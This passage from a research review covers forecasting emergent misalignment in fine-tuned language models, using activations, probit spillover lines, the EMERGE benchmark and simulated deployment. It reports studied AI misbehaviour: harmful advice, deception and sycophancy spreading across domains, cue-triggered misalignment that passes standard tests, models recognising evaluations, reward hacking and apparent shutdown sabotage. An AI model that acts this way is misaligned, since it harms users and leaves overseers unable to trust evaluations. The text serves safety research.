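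The method puts two worked answers from the training data into the prompt and finds the 100 features whose activity changes most. It then measures how strongly those features respond to material from another subject, such as engineering or law, and adds up the responses. If the total is high, the method predicts that training will change the score in that subject a lot.

For one Qwen model, 57 of the 100 features chosen in this way were also among the 100 that changed most in real fine-tuning. Across three models trained on 817 mathematics problems, predictions from the more consistent version of the method had correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the measured changes. Simply comparing the activations for the two subjects gave a correlation of 0.11 on the Qwen model.

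These correlations probably overstate how well the method would do on a new subject. The researchers chose the subjects for this test after seeing the results, taking those with the largest and smallest changes. Telling the largest changes from the smallest is easier than ranking the ones in between, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which subjects were extreme.

The method also predicts only the size of a change, not its direction. The Qwen model lost 9.8 points in engineering and gained 1.5 in biology, but the method ignores whether a score rose or fell. That simplification was reasonable here because most scores fell, but it would not help a developer who needed to know whether a dataset would make a model more or less honest.

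The method's reliance on examples in the prompt is a more serious obstacle to forecasting emergent misalignment, because such examples don't reproduce it. The method failed for a similar reason with reinforcement learning, where the features it picked from worked answers overlapped much less with those that changed. When the researchers substituted the features that had changed, the correlation became strong again, but finding those features requires the trained model.

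### Predicting which questions will go wrong

In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations can predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer harmfully. They recorded the activations for each test question before fine-tuning and summarised them by their strength along 150 random directions. They then fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that drops uninformative inputs, to predict the alignment score of the answers after fine-tuning.

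The formula accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it. This was true for activations from both the assistant model that was fine-tuned and its pretrained predecessor, which had no safety training. Shuffling the scores almost never produced results as good, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much the activations add to what common sense would predict. A question about weapons leaves more room for a harmful answer than one about gardening, and activations reflect a question's subject. The pretrained model's scores also correlated at about 0.3 with the misaligned models' scores on the two larger sets of questions. A good reference forecast would use each question's topic and the pretrained model's score on that question.

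The formula is also fitted to the scores of an already fine-tuned model, so it gives an estimate, not a forecast. It could reduce a developer's testing by picking out the questions most likely to reveal a problem. It can't compare two datasets, because its inputs come only from the test questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that if those inputs alone determined the scores, every narrow dataset would produce nearly the same score on each question, which isn't what they found. To forecast the effect of a new dataset, the formula would also need activations from the training data, and it would need to be tested on datasets not used to fit it.

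## Predicting behaviour in one domain from behaviour in another

After fine-tuning, a model's behaviour on the topic it was trained on is a more direct guide to how it will behave than its activations are. When Mukherjee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used this behaviour to predict behaviour on other topics, their estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

### The probit transform

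Rates don't fit well on a straight line because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A rise from 50% to 54% unsafe answers is minor, but a rise from 95% to 99% eliminates four-fifths of the remaining safe answers. The probit transform reflects this by stretching the scale near both ends. It replaces each rate with the value that has that share of the area under a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

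Mukherjee and colleagues found that rates in two domains often lie close to a straight line once both are on this scale:

> probit(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × probit(in-domain rate)

The intercept, α, determines how much spillover there is when the in-domain rate is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly spillover grows as the model learns the behaviour more thoroughly. In an invented example, α is −0.5 and β is 0.6:

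| In-domain rate | Its probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.64 | −1.49 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.49 | 69% |

In the first row, the model misbehaves more outside the training domain than inside it. This is expected, because any line with a slope between 0 and 1 gives a higher rate outside the domain when the rate inside is low enough, in this case below about 11%.

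### Accuracy on the line

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made the new set as similar to the original as they could. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The models lay close to a straight line when their new accuracies were plotted against their old ones on the probit scale.

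The researchers also showed how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill, s, each photograph has a difficulty, and the model classifies the photograph correctly with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ turns a probit back into a rate. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Accuracies on an old test set (1) and a new one (2) then lie exactly on a line with

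> β = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)
>
> α = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Harder photographs lower the intercept, and photographs that vary more in difficulty lower the slope. The researchers offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It also applies to spillover if "skill" means the strength of a model's unsafe tendency and "difficulty" means how hard it is to elicit that tendency with a given question. We would then expect a straight line if one general tendency governed the model's answers in both domains.

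*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models. (This is not the Miller who proposed the clustered error bars.) For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on one new test set. Changing the training settings, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line without shifting it. Language models can behave similarly. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports R² values of 0.94 to 0.99 on four new sets of reading questions.

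The pattern sometimes fails badly, though. On images of tissue from breast cancer patients, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues used the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They retrained the last layer of ten networks for different lengths of time, and within nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The decline was not visible when they plotted all ten networks together at a single training length.

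Other exceptions depend on the data or the training method. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the relation stays curved even on the probit scale when the training data contains misleading shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that varying the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) and its settings didn't necessarily produce a line either. Unsafe advice was therefore not guaranteed to follow a line.

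### The spillover experiment

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3, OLMo-3, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. They studied two "personas", their term for consistent patterns of behaviour.

For the unsafe persona, they trained models on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then tested each model on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself jobs and social advice. For the sycophantic persona, the training subject was law or medicine, and the other test subjects included finance, security and sport. This gives 18 pairs of a training domain and a different test domain. The main results cover 14 of them, excluding sycophancy learned from medical data.

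The researchers varied the training settings to get a range of rates for each pair. They tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01 on every model. They varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) only on the larger Qwen model. All runs used the same optimiser.

The very wide range of learning rates makes a high R² easier to get. At the lowest rates a model hardly changes, so it rarely gives unsafe answers in any domain, while a model that has learned the advice thoroughly often gives them in several. A line that separates these two groups can account for most of the variation but give only rough predictions for the runs a developer would actually use, which are mostly near the top of the range.

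### How well the line predicts

All 14 main pairs had an R² of at least 0.9 with the five models pooled, and medical and do-it-yourself advice had an R² of 0.97. Unlike with the tissue images, pooling doesn't seem to have hidden opposite trends within the models. When the researchers fitted each model separately, the median R² was 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy.

These figures come from the same runs used to fit the lines. In a harder test, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it, unchanged, to predict the fifth model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. They also repeated the test by model family, leaving out the two Qwen models together.

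| Test | Unsafe | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R², one family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Median error, one model left out (points) | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Median error, one family left out (points) | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Negative R², one model left out | 7 of 50 tests | 0 of 40 tests |

The errors are RMSEs on the ordinary percentage scale, and they are nearly the same for both personas even though the R² values are very different. The R² of 0.94 for sycophancy therefore doesn't mean that its estimates are much closer in percentage points. An error of 10 points is small enough to distinguish a model that gives unsafe cooking advice 20% of the time from one that does so 60% of the time, but too large to show whether a model is below a limit of 5%.

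R² here compares the line's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the left-out model's own average rate, which nobody would know in advance. A more practical baseline would be the out-of-domain rate that the other four models reached under the same settings, similar to the transfer from weaker models in AlignmentForecastBench. The published scores don't show whether the line would beat that baseline.

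OLMo-3 was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was only 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. In the invented example, at an in-domain rate of 95%, replacing a slope of 0.6 with 0.16 would lower the out-of-domain rate from 69% to 41%. A developer who used the other models' line to predict OLMo-3's behaviour would have expected far more spillover than occurred.

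OLMo-3 also had an R² of −6.81 for cooking advice after the same training, although the prediction error, 14.3 points, was only moderately worse than usual. R² was so low because OLMo-3's rates of unsafe cooking advice varied little between runs, so predicting their average for every run would have given very little error.

The 90 tests with one model left out use only four training datasets, and the line was fitted to results from all four. The tests are therefore evidence of how well the line predicts results for new models, but they provide little evidence about new datasets.

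A fitted line also depends on the judge used to measure the rates. The researchers rescored 547,156 answers about medicine and do-it-yourself jobs using the instructions from the original insecure-code study. Under those instructions, 4.3% of the answers were classed as misaligned, while 25.4% were classed as unsafe under the researchers' own. The relation was roughly linear under both sets, with similar slopes, but a developer who fitted a line with one judge and measured a new model with the other could make a badly wrong prediction.

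### What moves a model along the line

Most training settings changed how thoroughly the models learned the bad advice, but not how much of it spread to other domains at a given level of learning. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced unsafe do-it-yourself advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice. On the larger Qwen model, changing the weight decay or switching to LoRA altered the slope by at most 0.13 in any test domain.

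This would be a problem for a developer who hopes to adjust the learning rate so that a model learns the intended behaviour without changing in other domains. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a different result for insecure code. They trained 12 open models on it and tested them repeatedly during training, using 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as violence and power-seeking. They counted a model as misaligned if it did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code.

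Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment. In five of them, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

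A probit line could produce a little of this effect, because the probit scale stretches small differences near 100%. In the invented example, lowering the in-domain rate from 99% to 95% lowers the out-of-domain rate from 81% to 69%. The reduction in GPT-4o was much larger. Once a model has learned the coding task completely, its score on that task can't rise, so the score can't be used to detect misalignment that develops later. Across checkpoints, the correlation between progress on the coding task and misalignment averaged only 0.07.

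When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned. This happened after 38.6% of the task progress on average, and stopping early never prevented it while keeping 90% of the performance. The result agrees with that of Mukherjee and colleagues, who also trained models on advice. The difference also fits the earlier evidence that spillover is stronger when the training data resembles the test questions. In-domain behaviour seems to predict spillover well between kinds of advice, but poorly when the training data looks nothing like the test.

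### What changes the slope

The choice of layers to train had a much larger effect on the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. For medical training and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model. On the larger Qwen model, training the last three layers also gave lower slopes than training every layer, by a median of 0.28.

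A lower slope doesn't always mean less spillover. Two lines with the same intercept but different slopes cross at an in-domain rate of 50%, and below that rate the shallower line predicts more spillover. The researchers therefore also compared the measured rates directly. They paired 302 runs that trained the first layers with 302 that trained the last layers, matching the in-domain rates in each pair to within two percentage points.

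Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 1.95 points. But where both models gave unsafe in-domain answers at least half the time, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower rate in 94% of comparisons, compared with about 52% of the rest. Training the last layers therefore seems to help once a model has learned the behaviour well, which is also when spillover is worst. Most of the matched runs came from the larger Qwen model, so the size of the benefit in other models is less certain.

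Whichever layers the researchers trained, the models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain. A developer would need to know which kind of behaviour the model will learn from the data before relying on the choice of layers to keep that behaviour within the training domain.

The cause of the depth effect is unknown. Steering was most effective in the middle layers and showed no consistent trend in slope with depth, so the results don't clearly support the idea that some layers hold a general representation of unsafe behaviour. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored it against reference answers, so it isn't limited to bad behaviour or to verdicts from a language model.

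### When the estimate is useful

Predicting behaviour in one domain from behaviour in another is estimation rather than forecasting, because it starts from a trained model. It also works only for pairs of domains that someone has already tested on other fine-tuned models, so it cannot detect unexpected kinds of spillover.

One measured rate can also be a poor guide to specific behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. They also measured each model's misalignment rate on the eight questions commonly used to study emergent misalignment. This rate correlated strongly (0.84) with the average change in behaviour. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale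 where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. This doesn't contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' result, because each of their lines keeps the dataset and the behaviour fixed, while these pairs could involve different datasets. It suggests, though, that a line for unsafe advice shouldn't be used to estimate deception.

For image classifiers, researchers can fit the line without knowing the right answers in the new domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which two networks agree often follows the same line as their accuracy, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. The method would probably save little work for unsafe advice, because checking whether two models agree would require judging whether each answer was safe, and those judgments already give the out-of-domain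 rate.

Asking a finished model a few hundred questions about cooking takes little effort, so a developer should often just do that. The line is more useful when the out-of-domain test takes a lot of work, for example because it needs medical experts or long conversations. The developer could run that test on a few fine-tuned models, fit the line, and estimate the results for the other models from an easier in-domain test. If all the models share one line with a positive slope, the model with the highest in-domain rate also has the highest estimated spillover, so the developer needs to fit the line only to estimate the size of the spillover, not to rank the models.

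The in-domain test has to be fairly large, because small errors in a rate near 100% change the prediction a lot. If a model gives unsafe answers to 95% of 256 medical questions, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 92% to 98%. On the invented line, that range corresponds to out-of-domain rates of 64% to 76%, before allowing for any error in the line.

The developer could also use the line in a real forecast if they could predict the in-domain rate before training. Suppose earlier runs with similar data and settings ended with in-domain rates between 80% and 95%. The invented line would then give an out-of-domain rate between 50% and 69%, and the line's own error would widen that range. The forecast would often still be precise enough to justify rejecting a dataset, and the developer could register it before starting the run.

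## What the choice of tests lets a score show

The probit line works only for pairs of domains that someone has already tested, and every other score in this field has its own limits. The table compares the main cases but doesn't rank them, because the studies used different measures on different outcomes.

| Case | Target of the forecast | Timing | New to the forecaster | Reference forecast | Score |
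|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey on insecure code | How surprising each result was | After training, before publication | The results | None | None |
| Decomposed forecaster of Chen and colleagues | Whether each of 16 failure modes rises | Before training | Models and datasets, but not failure modes | Each failure mode's base rate: Brier 0.153 | Brier 0.134 |
| Model trained to imitate its fine-tuned copies | How evil the answers are | Before training | Half of 100 advice subjects | Real answers, shuffled across datasets | Better with 4 billion parameters, worse with 0.5 billion |
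| *From Data to Behavior* | How often a model names a hidden favourite | Before training | Four outcomes, if the scale factor didn't depend on them | No change: average error 46.0 points | 40.5 points |
| Persona vectors, tested by Liu and colleagues | Which values shift together | Before training | All outcomes | Similarity of descriptions: rank correlation 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probit line of Mukherjee and colleagues | Out-of-domain rate, from the in-domain rate | After training | One model at a time | The new model's own average rate | Median R² 0.67 (unsafe), 0.94 (sycophantic) |
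| Simulated deployment by Williams and colleagues | Rates of 20 misbehaviours in use | After training | Users' conversations with GPT-5.4 | Rates under the previous model | Closer for 11 of 20, no better on average |

None of these studies fitted a forecaster to some behaviours and then scored it on others. The two activation methods don't learn from past outcomes, so they could make forecasts for a behaviour that has none, but their forecasts were not very accurate.

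A score is an average over the cases tested, so a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 should score about 0.80 again, apart from luck, on new cases from the same range of models, datasets, behaviours and prompts. Expecting the same score on other cases requires a separate argument that they are similar in the ways that matter. Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about behaviour, practical impact and causes, which need different kinds of evidence. A good Brier score on quiz outcomes supports a claim about behaviour on the quiz, but it doesn't show that the forecasts prevent harm or that the forecaster knows why the training had its effect.

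### Behaviours nobody listed

A forecaster that gives a probability for each of sixteen failure modes makes no prediction about any others. How much this matters depends on whether misalignment is one general tendency or several separate ones. If one tendency governs every kind of bad behaviour, forecasts for the listed kinds will also apply to the unlisted ones.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE that bears on this. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers removed the items on the subject of its training data, so that what remained measured spillover. They scored each behaviour by the share of the possible worsening that occurred:

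> Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0.425 from a starting rate of 60% is a rise of 17 percentage points. Twelve of the 13 datasets also had a control trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly shifted.

The misalignment rate on the eight usual questions was a good guide to the average shift, but it left 40.5% of the variation in the behaviour profiles unexplained. It tracked some behaviours much better than others, accounting for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Two datasets, insecure code and flawed mathematics, produced a rate of zero on the usual questions when averaged over the eight models. Yet the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics shifted deception by 0.31.

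Some of the differences between profiles may be due to chance in training. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate on the usual questions, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Re-testing a single model on resampled questions gave a difference of only 0.07. But the researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so they couldn't measure how much repeating the training would change its profile. The profiles of the most misaligned models also looked more alike, perhaps because those models had less room to differ.

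So a forecast that a dataset is generally hazardous probably also holds, in part, for behaviours that nobody listed. A forecast that a dataset is safe holds less well for them, because a model can score zero on one set of questions and still have become more deceptive.

Chen and colleagues suggest using their broad spillover score to forecast whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, which would avoid having to name the behaviour beforehand. Someone would still need a rule for deciding what counts as misalignment when the results come in.

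### Quizzes, conversations and recognisable tests

A forecaster that learned from multiple-choice answers may not predict behaviour in conversation, and the name of a failure mode can hide this gap.

Gupta and colleagues describe how a test can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. One group found that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A forecaster trained on the first group's results would have learned to predict confusion about instructions, mislabelled as self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues also audited a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that in 18% of its scenarios the prompt lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone.

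Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. In tests designed to detect misalignment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

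Those figures are for a frontier model that reasons before it answers. Most spillover experiments use smaller models, which often answer immediately and may not react to being tested at all. But as forecasters turn to stronger models, a low rate on a quiz could increasingly reflect how the model behaves when tested rather than how it behaves elsewhere.

### Models that pass the standard test

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a clean result can mislead. It took models that appeared safe on the usual questions and asked them the same questions in a form that resembled the training data.

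In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. On the eight usual questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers then wrote a version of each question related to the sea. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, the answers were fine, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned. Of the answers about making money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

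They found a much larger effect with insecure code. They mixed it in various proportions with helpful, harmless chat and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, at least three times each. They asked the usual questions both with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as Python text.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, with the coding format |
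|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When the fine-tuned models saw the coding format, they gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views, as in ordinary emergent misalignment, rather than only writing bad code. The same format didn't make the original GPT-4o misaligned.

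These results also change the interpretation of one of the original controls, insecure code written for a computer security class, which had seemed not to cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that dataset and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but a misalignment rate of 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero either way. For GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, the rate on questions mentioning a class was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion largely holds for that model.

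The researchers think fine-tuning both shifts the model's behaviour everywhere and teaches behaviour tied to features of the training prompts. Adding good examples mostly removes the general shift, because they penalise misbehaviour in ordinary contexts but not in the contexts that only the bad examples share. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers some evidence about what keeps a behaviour tied to its context. Its experiments trained a model under an instruction to play a character, such as a competitor. When the model was first trained to respond normally under that instruction, later training in reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) spread much more widely. The paper's measure of how far the behaviour stayed confined to the character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. What a model learns in a context therefore seems more likely to spread if the model already behaves normally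 there.

Retraining does help. When Dubiński and colleagues further trained an insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples, its rate under the coding format fell to 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate without the format, but it is small enough that a developer might reasonably accept it.

The outcome label used to score a forecast depends on whether the test includes the right cue. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 datasets a 10% chance of causing misalignment, and the usual questions detect it in 10 of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. If questions with the right cues would detect misalignment in 50 datasets, the same forecasts would score 0.41 on those questions.

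The average rate of bad answers under the coding format rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A forecaster who assumes a steady rise could score well on the average but badly on those questions.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cue. A forecaster who reads the dataset is more likely to guess it, and could give one probability for ordinary prompts and another for prompts that imitate the form of the suspicious examples. The researchers could then test both predictions.

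### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 300 answers and none is bad. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The same shortcut, 3 divided by the number of answers, works for any reasonably large sample. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers.

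The limit holds only if the judge recognises every bad answer. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 300. The model trained on fish recipes gave about 800 answers to the usual questions with no failures, which puts the rate on those questions below about 0.4%. That is consistent with a rate of 8.7% on the question about a fishing trip, because the sample contained no questions about fishing.

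Repeated answers to the same question also add less information than they seem to. Those 800 answers came from only eight questions, so the sample size is eight for estimating what share of similar questions would bring out bad answers. Getting no bad answers from any of the eight is compatible with a share of up to 31%.

Prompts drawn at random from real use are representative of it, but they can easily miss rare contexts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none that do. A developer who knows what the training data looked like would learn more from 300 prompts written to resemble it, though the resulting rate wouldn't describe ordinary use.

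### Ordinary data, other recipes and larger runs

Planted flaws are convenient for researchers, but a dataset made up entirely of bad advice is unusual. A developer's real data will probably have a few bad examples scattered among many good ones. With this kind of mixture, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only in response to a cue. They found it even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture.

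This suggests another explanation for a puzzling result in AlignmentForecastBench. Adding sycophantic examples to the UltraChat conversations hardly increased the number of "yes" labels, even when half the data was sycophantic. The added examples may have had little effect, or they may have made the model sycophantic only in similar conversations, which a multiple-choice quiz wouldn't reveal. Asking the quiz questions in the style of the added examples would help distinguish these explanations.

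What a score shows also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues say they haven't tested their forecaster beyond supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. In EMERGE, the training method may explain why Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no shift on any behaviour after training on any of the 13 datasets. Its average shift was 0.001, compared with 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen3.8-27B uses ordinary attention (the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text) in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers' LoRA adapters left the alternative mechanism in the other 48 layers unchanged, which they suggest as a possible reason for the result. If they are right, training every parameter might make the same model misaligned on the same data, and a forecast of no misalignment would then be correct for the LoRA training but wrong for full training.

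Model size was not a reliable guide in EMERGE. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the eight models and had the second-largest average shift.

Small supervised experiments could err in either direction when used to predict the effects of reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, trained models at Anthropic with reinforcement learning until the models learned to cheat on tasks. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The small experiments showed a similar pattern, in which a problem hidden in one context appears in another.

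However, one remedy worked better in that large run than in the small ones. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as permitted or requested, so training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. In the supervised experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, it often worked on ordinary prompts, but other instructions could bring the behaviour back. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on facts that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The model then sometimes claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

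Two further experiments suggest why the results differed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, usually with its reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the trivia answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. A forecaster trained only on supervised runs that used another model's answers might therefore overestimate this kind of spillover in reinforcement learning.

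### Effects the forecaster may have read about

A language model released in 2026 was probably trained on text about emergent misalignment, and the people who design forecasting methods have probably read about it too. Chen and colleagues included the broad spillover score because earlier studies had found that narrow training could produce a broadly misaligned character. Nobody could have designed the forecaster that way in February 2025. Using this knowledge is legitimate, but the forecaster's score then reflects skill at predicting an effect that researchers already understood fairly well.

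The new datasets prevent simple recall, because nobody had published what would happen to GPT-4.1 after training on sycophantic business advice. A test that reused famous datasets would be much weaker, because a forecaster that predicts training on insecure code will make GPT-4o praise dictators may only be recalling a newspaper article.

Remembered results can also be wrong in a new setting. A forecaster that had read the original study would confidently predict no misalignment from the educational dataset, but that prediction would be wrong for GPT-4.1 in a classroom context.

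A similar worry applies to the models under test. Domingues and colleagues took their test items from established benchmarks and can't rule out that the models saw some of them during initial training. A model that has memorised the right answers might keep giving them even if fine-tuning has changed how it handles unfamiliar questions.

Surprising cases are the best test of whether a forecaster can go beyond what is already known, but few are available. The project that trained models to imitate their fine-tuned copies couldn't reproduce any surprising cases in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

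### Simulating deployment

Taking prompts from real users brings tests closer to real use. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A language model with fixed instructions checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts of the rates after release. Once the new model was released, they used the same instructions to check real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

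These estimates come after training, so they can't help a developer choose a dataset. But they avoid two of the problems above, because the prompts include the contexts users commonly supply and the simulated conversations seem about as natural to the new model as real ones. On three measures of whether the model recognised a test, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

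Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, covered some of these misbehaviours. On those, the method was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that reused the previous release's rates could also get a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every release. The researchers had preregistered a comparison with that forecast, and for GPT-5.4 their method was no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. A forecast is most useful for those categories, although nobody knows in advance which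 they will be.

The researchers also found that the main cause of the errors was the artificial environment, where, for example, tools didn't respond as they would in real use. They had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own users, which removed any difference between the old and new conversations, and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors remained, including the 21-fold underestimate of how often it would use its browser as a calculator. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For coding agents, the team later used a language model with access to the original files and records to imitate the tools. Another model then did no better than chance at picking the real transcript from a pair.

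The method can also find behaviours that nobody listed, because an automated auditor searches the simulated replies for new problems. The researchers say this would have caught the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 came out, but that is a single example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast that no new misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their later audit of real conversations found none. By the rule of three, excluding such a rate requires about 100,000 conversations with no new misbehaviour and an auditor that misses nothing.

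A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a rare disaster. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in it. The main sample also left out business accounts, coding tools and software that calls the model directly. Instructions to answer in a fixed format are probably more common in those settings than in ordinary chat, so the simulation might well have missed the cue that revealed misalignment in the insecure-code models.

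OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to the company's safety review, alongside targeted tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Outside researchers could also use it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat in place of the private conversations, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough to compare a fine-tuned open model with the original, which would give spillover forecasters more realistic outcomes to predict than a quiz does.

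### How to widen the range

A defender of the existing forecasters could fairly reply that every forecasting record has a limited range. Someone who has forecast rain in London for twenty years has no record for Lima, but that doesn't make the London forecasts worthless. The decomposed forecaster has also gone beyond familiar cases by predicting results for stronger models and new datasets. Its AUROC stayed near 0.80 on average when the researchers redrew the split at random.

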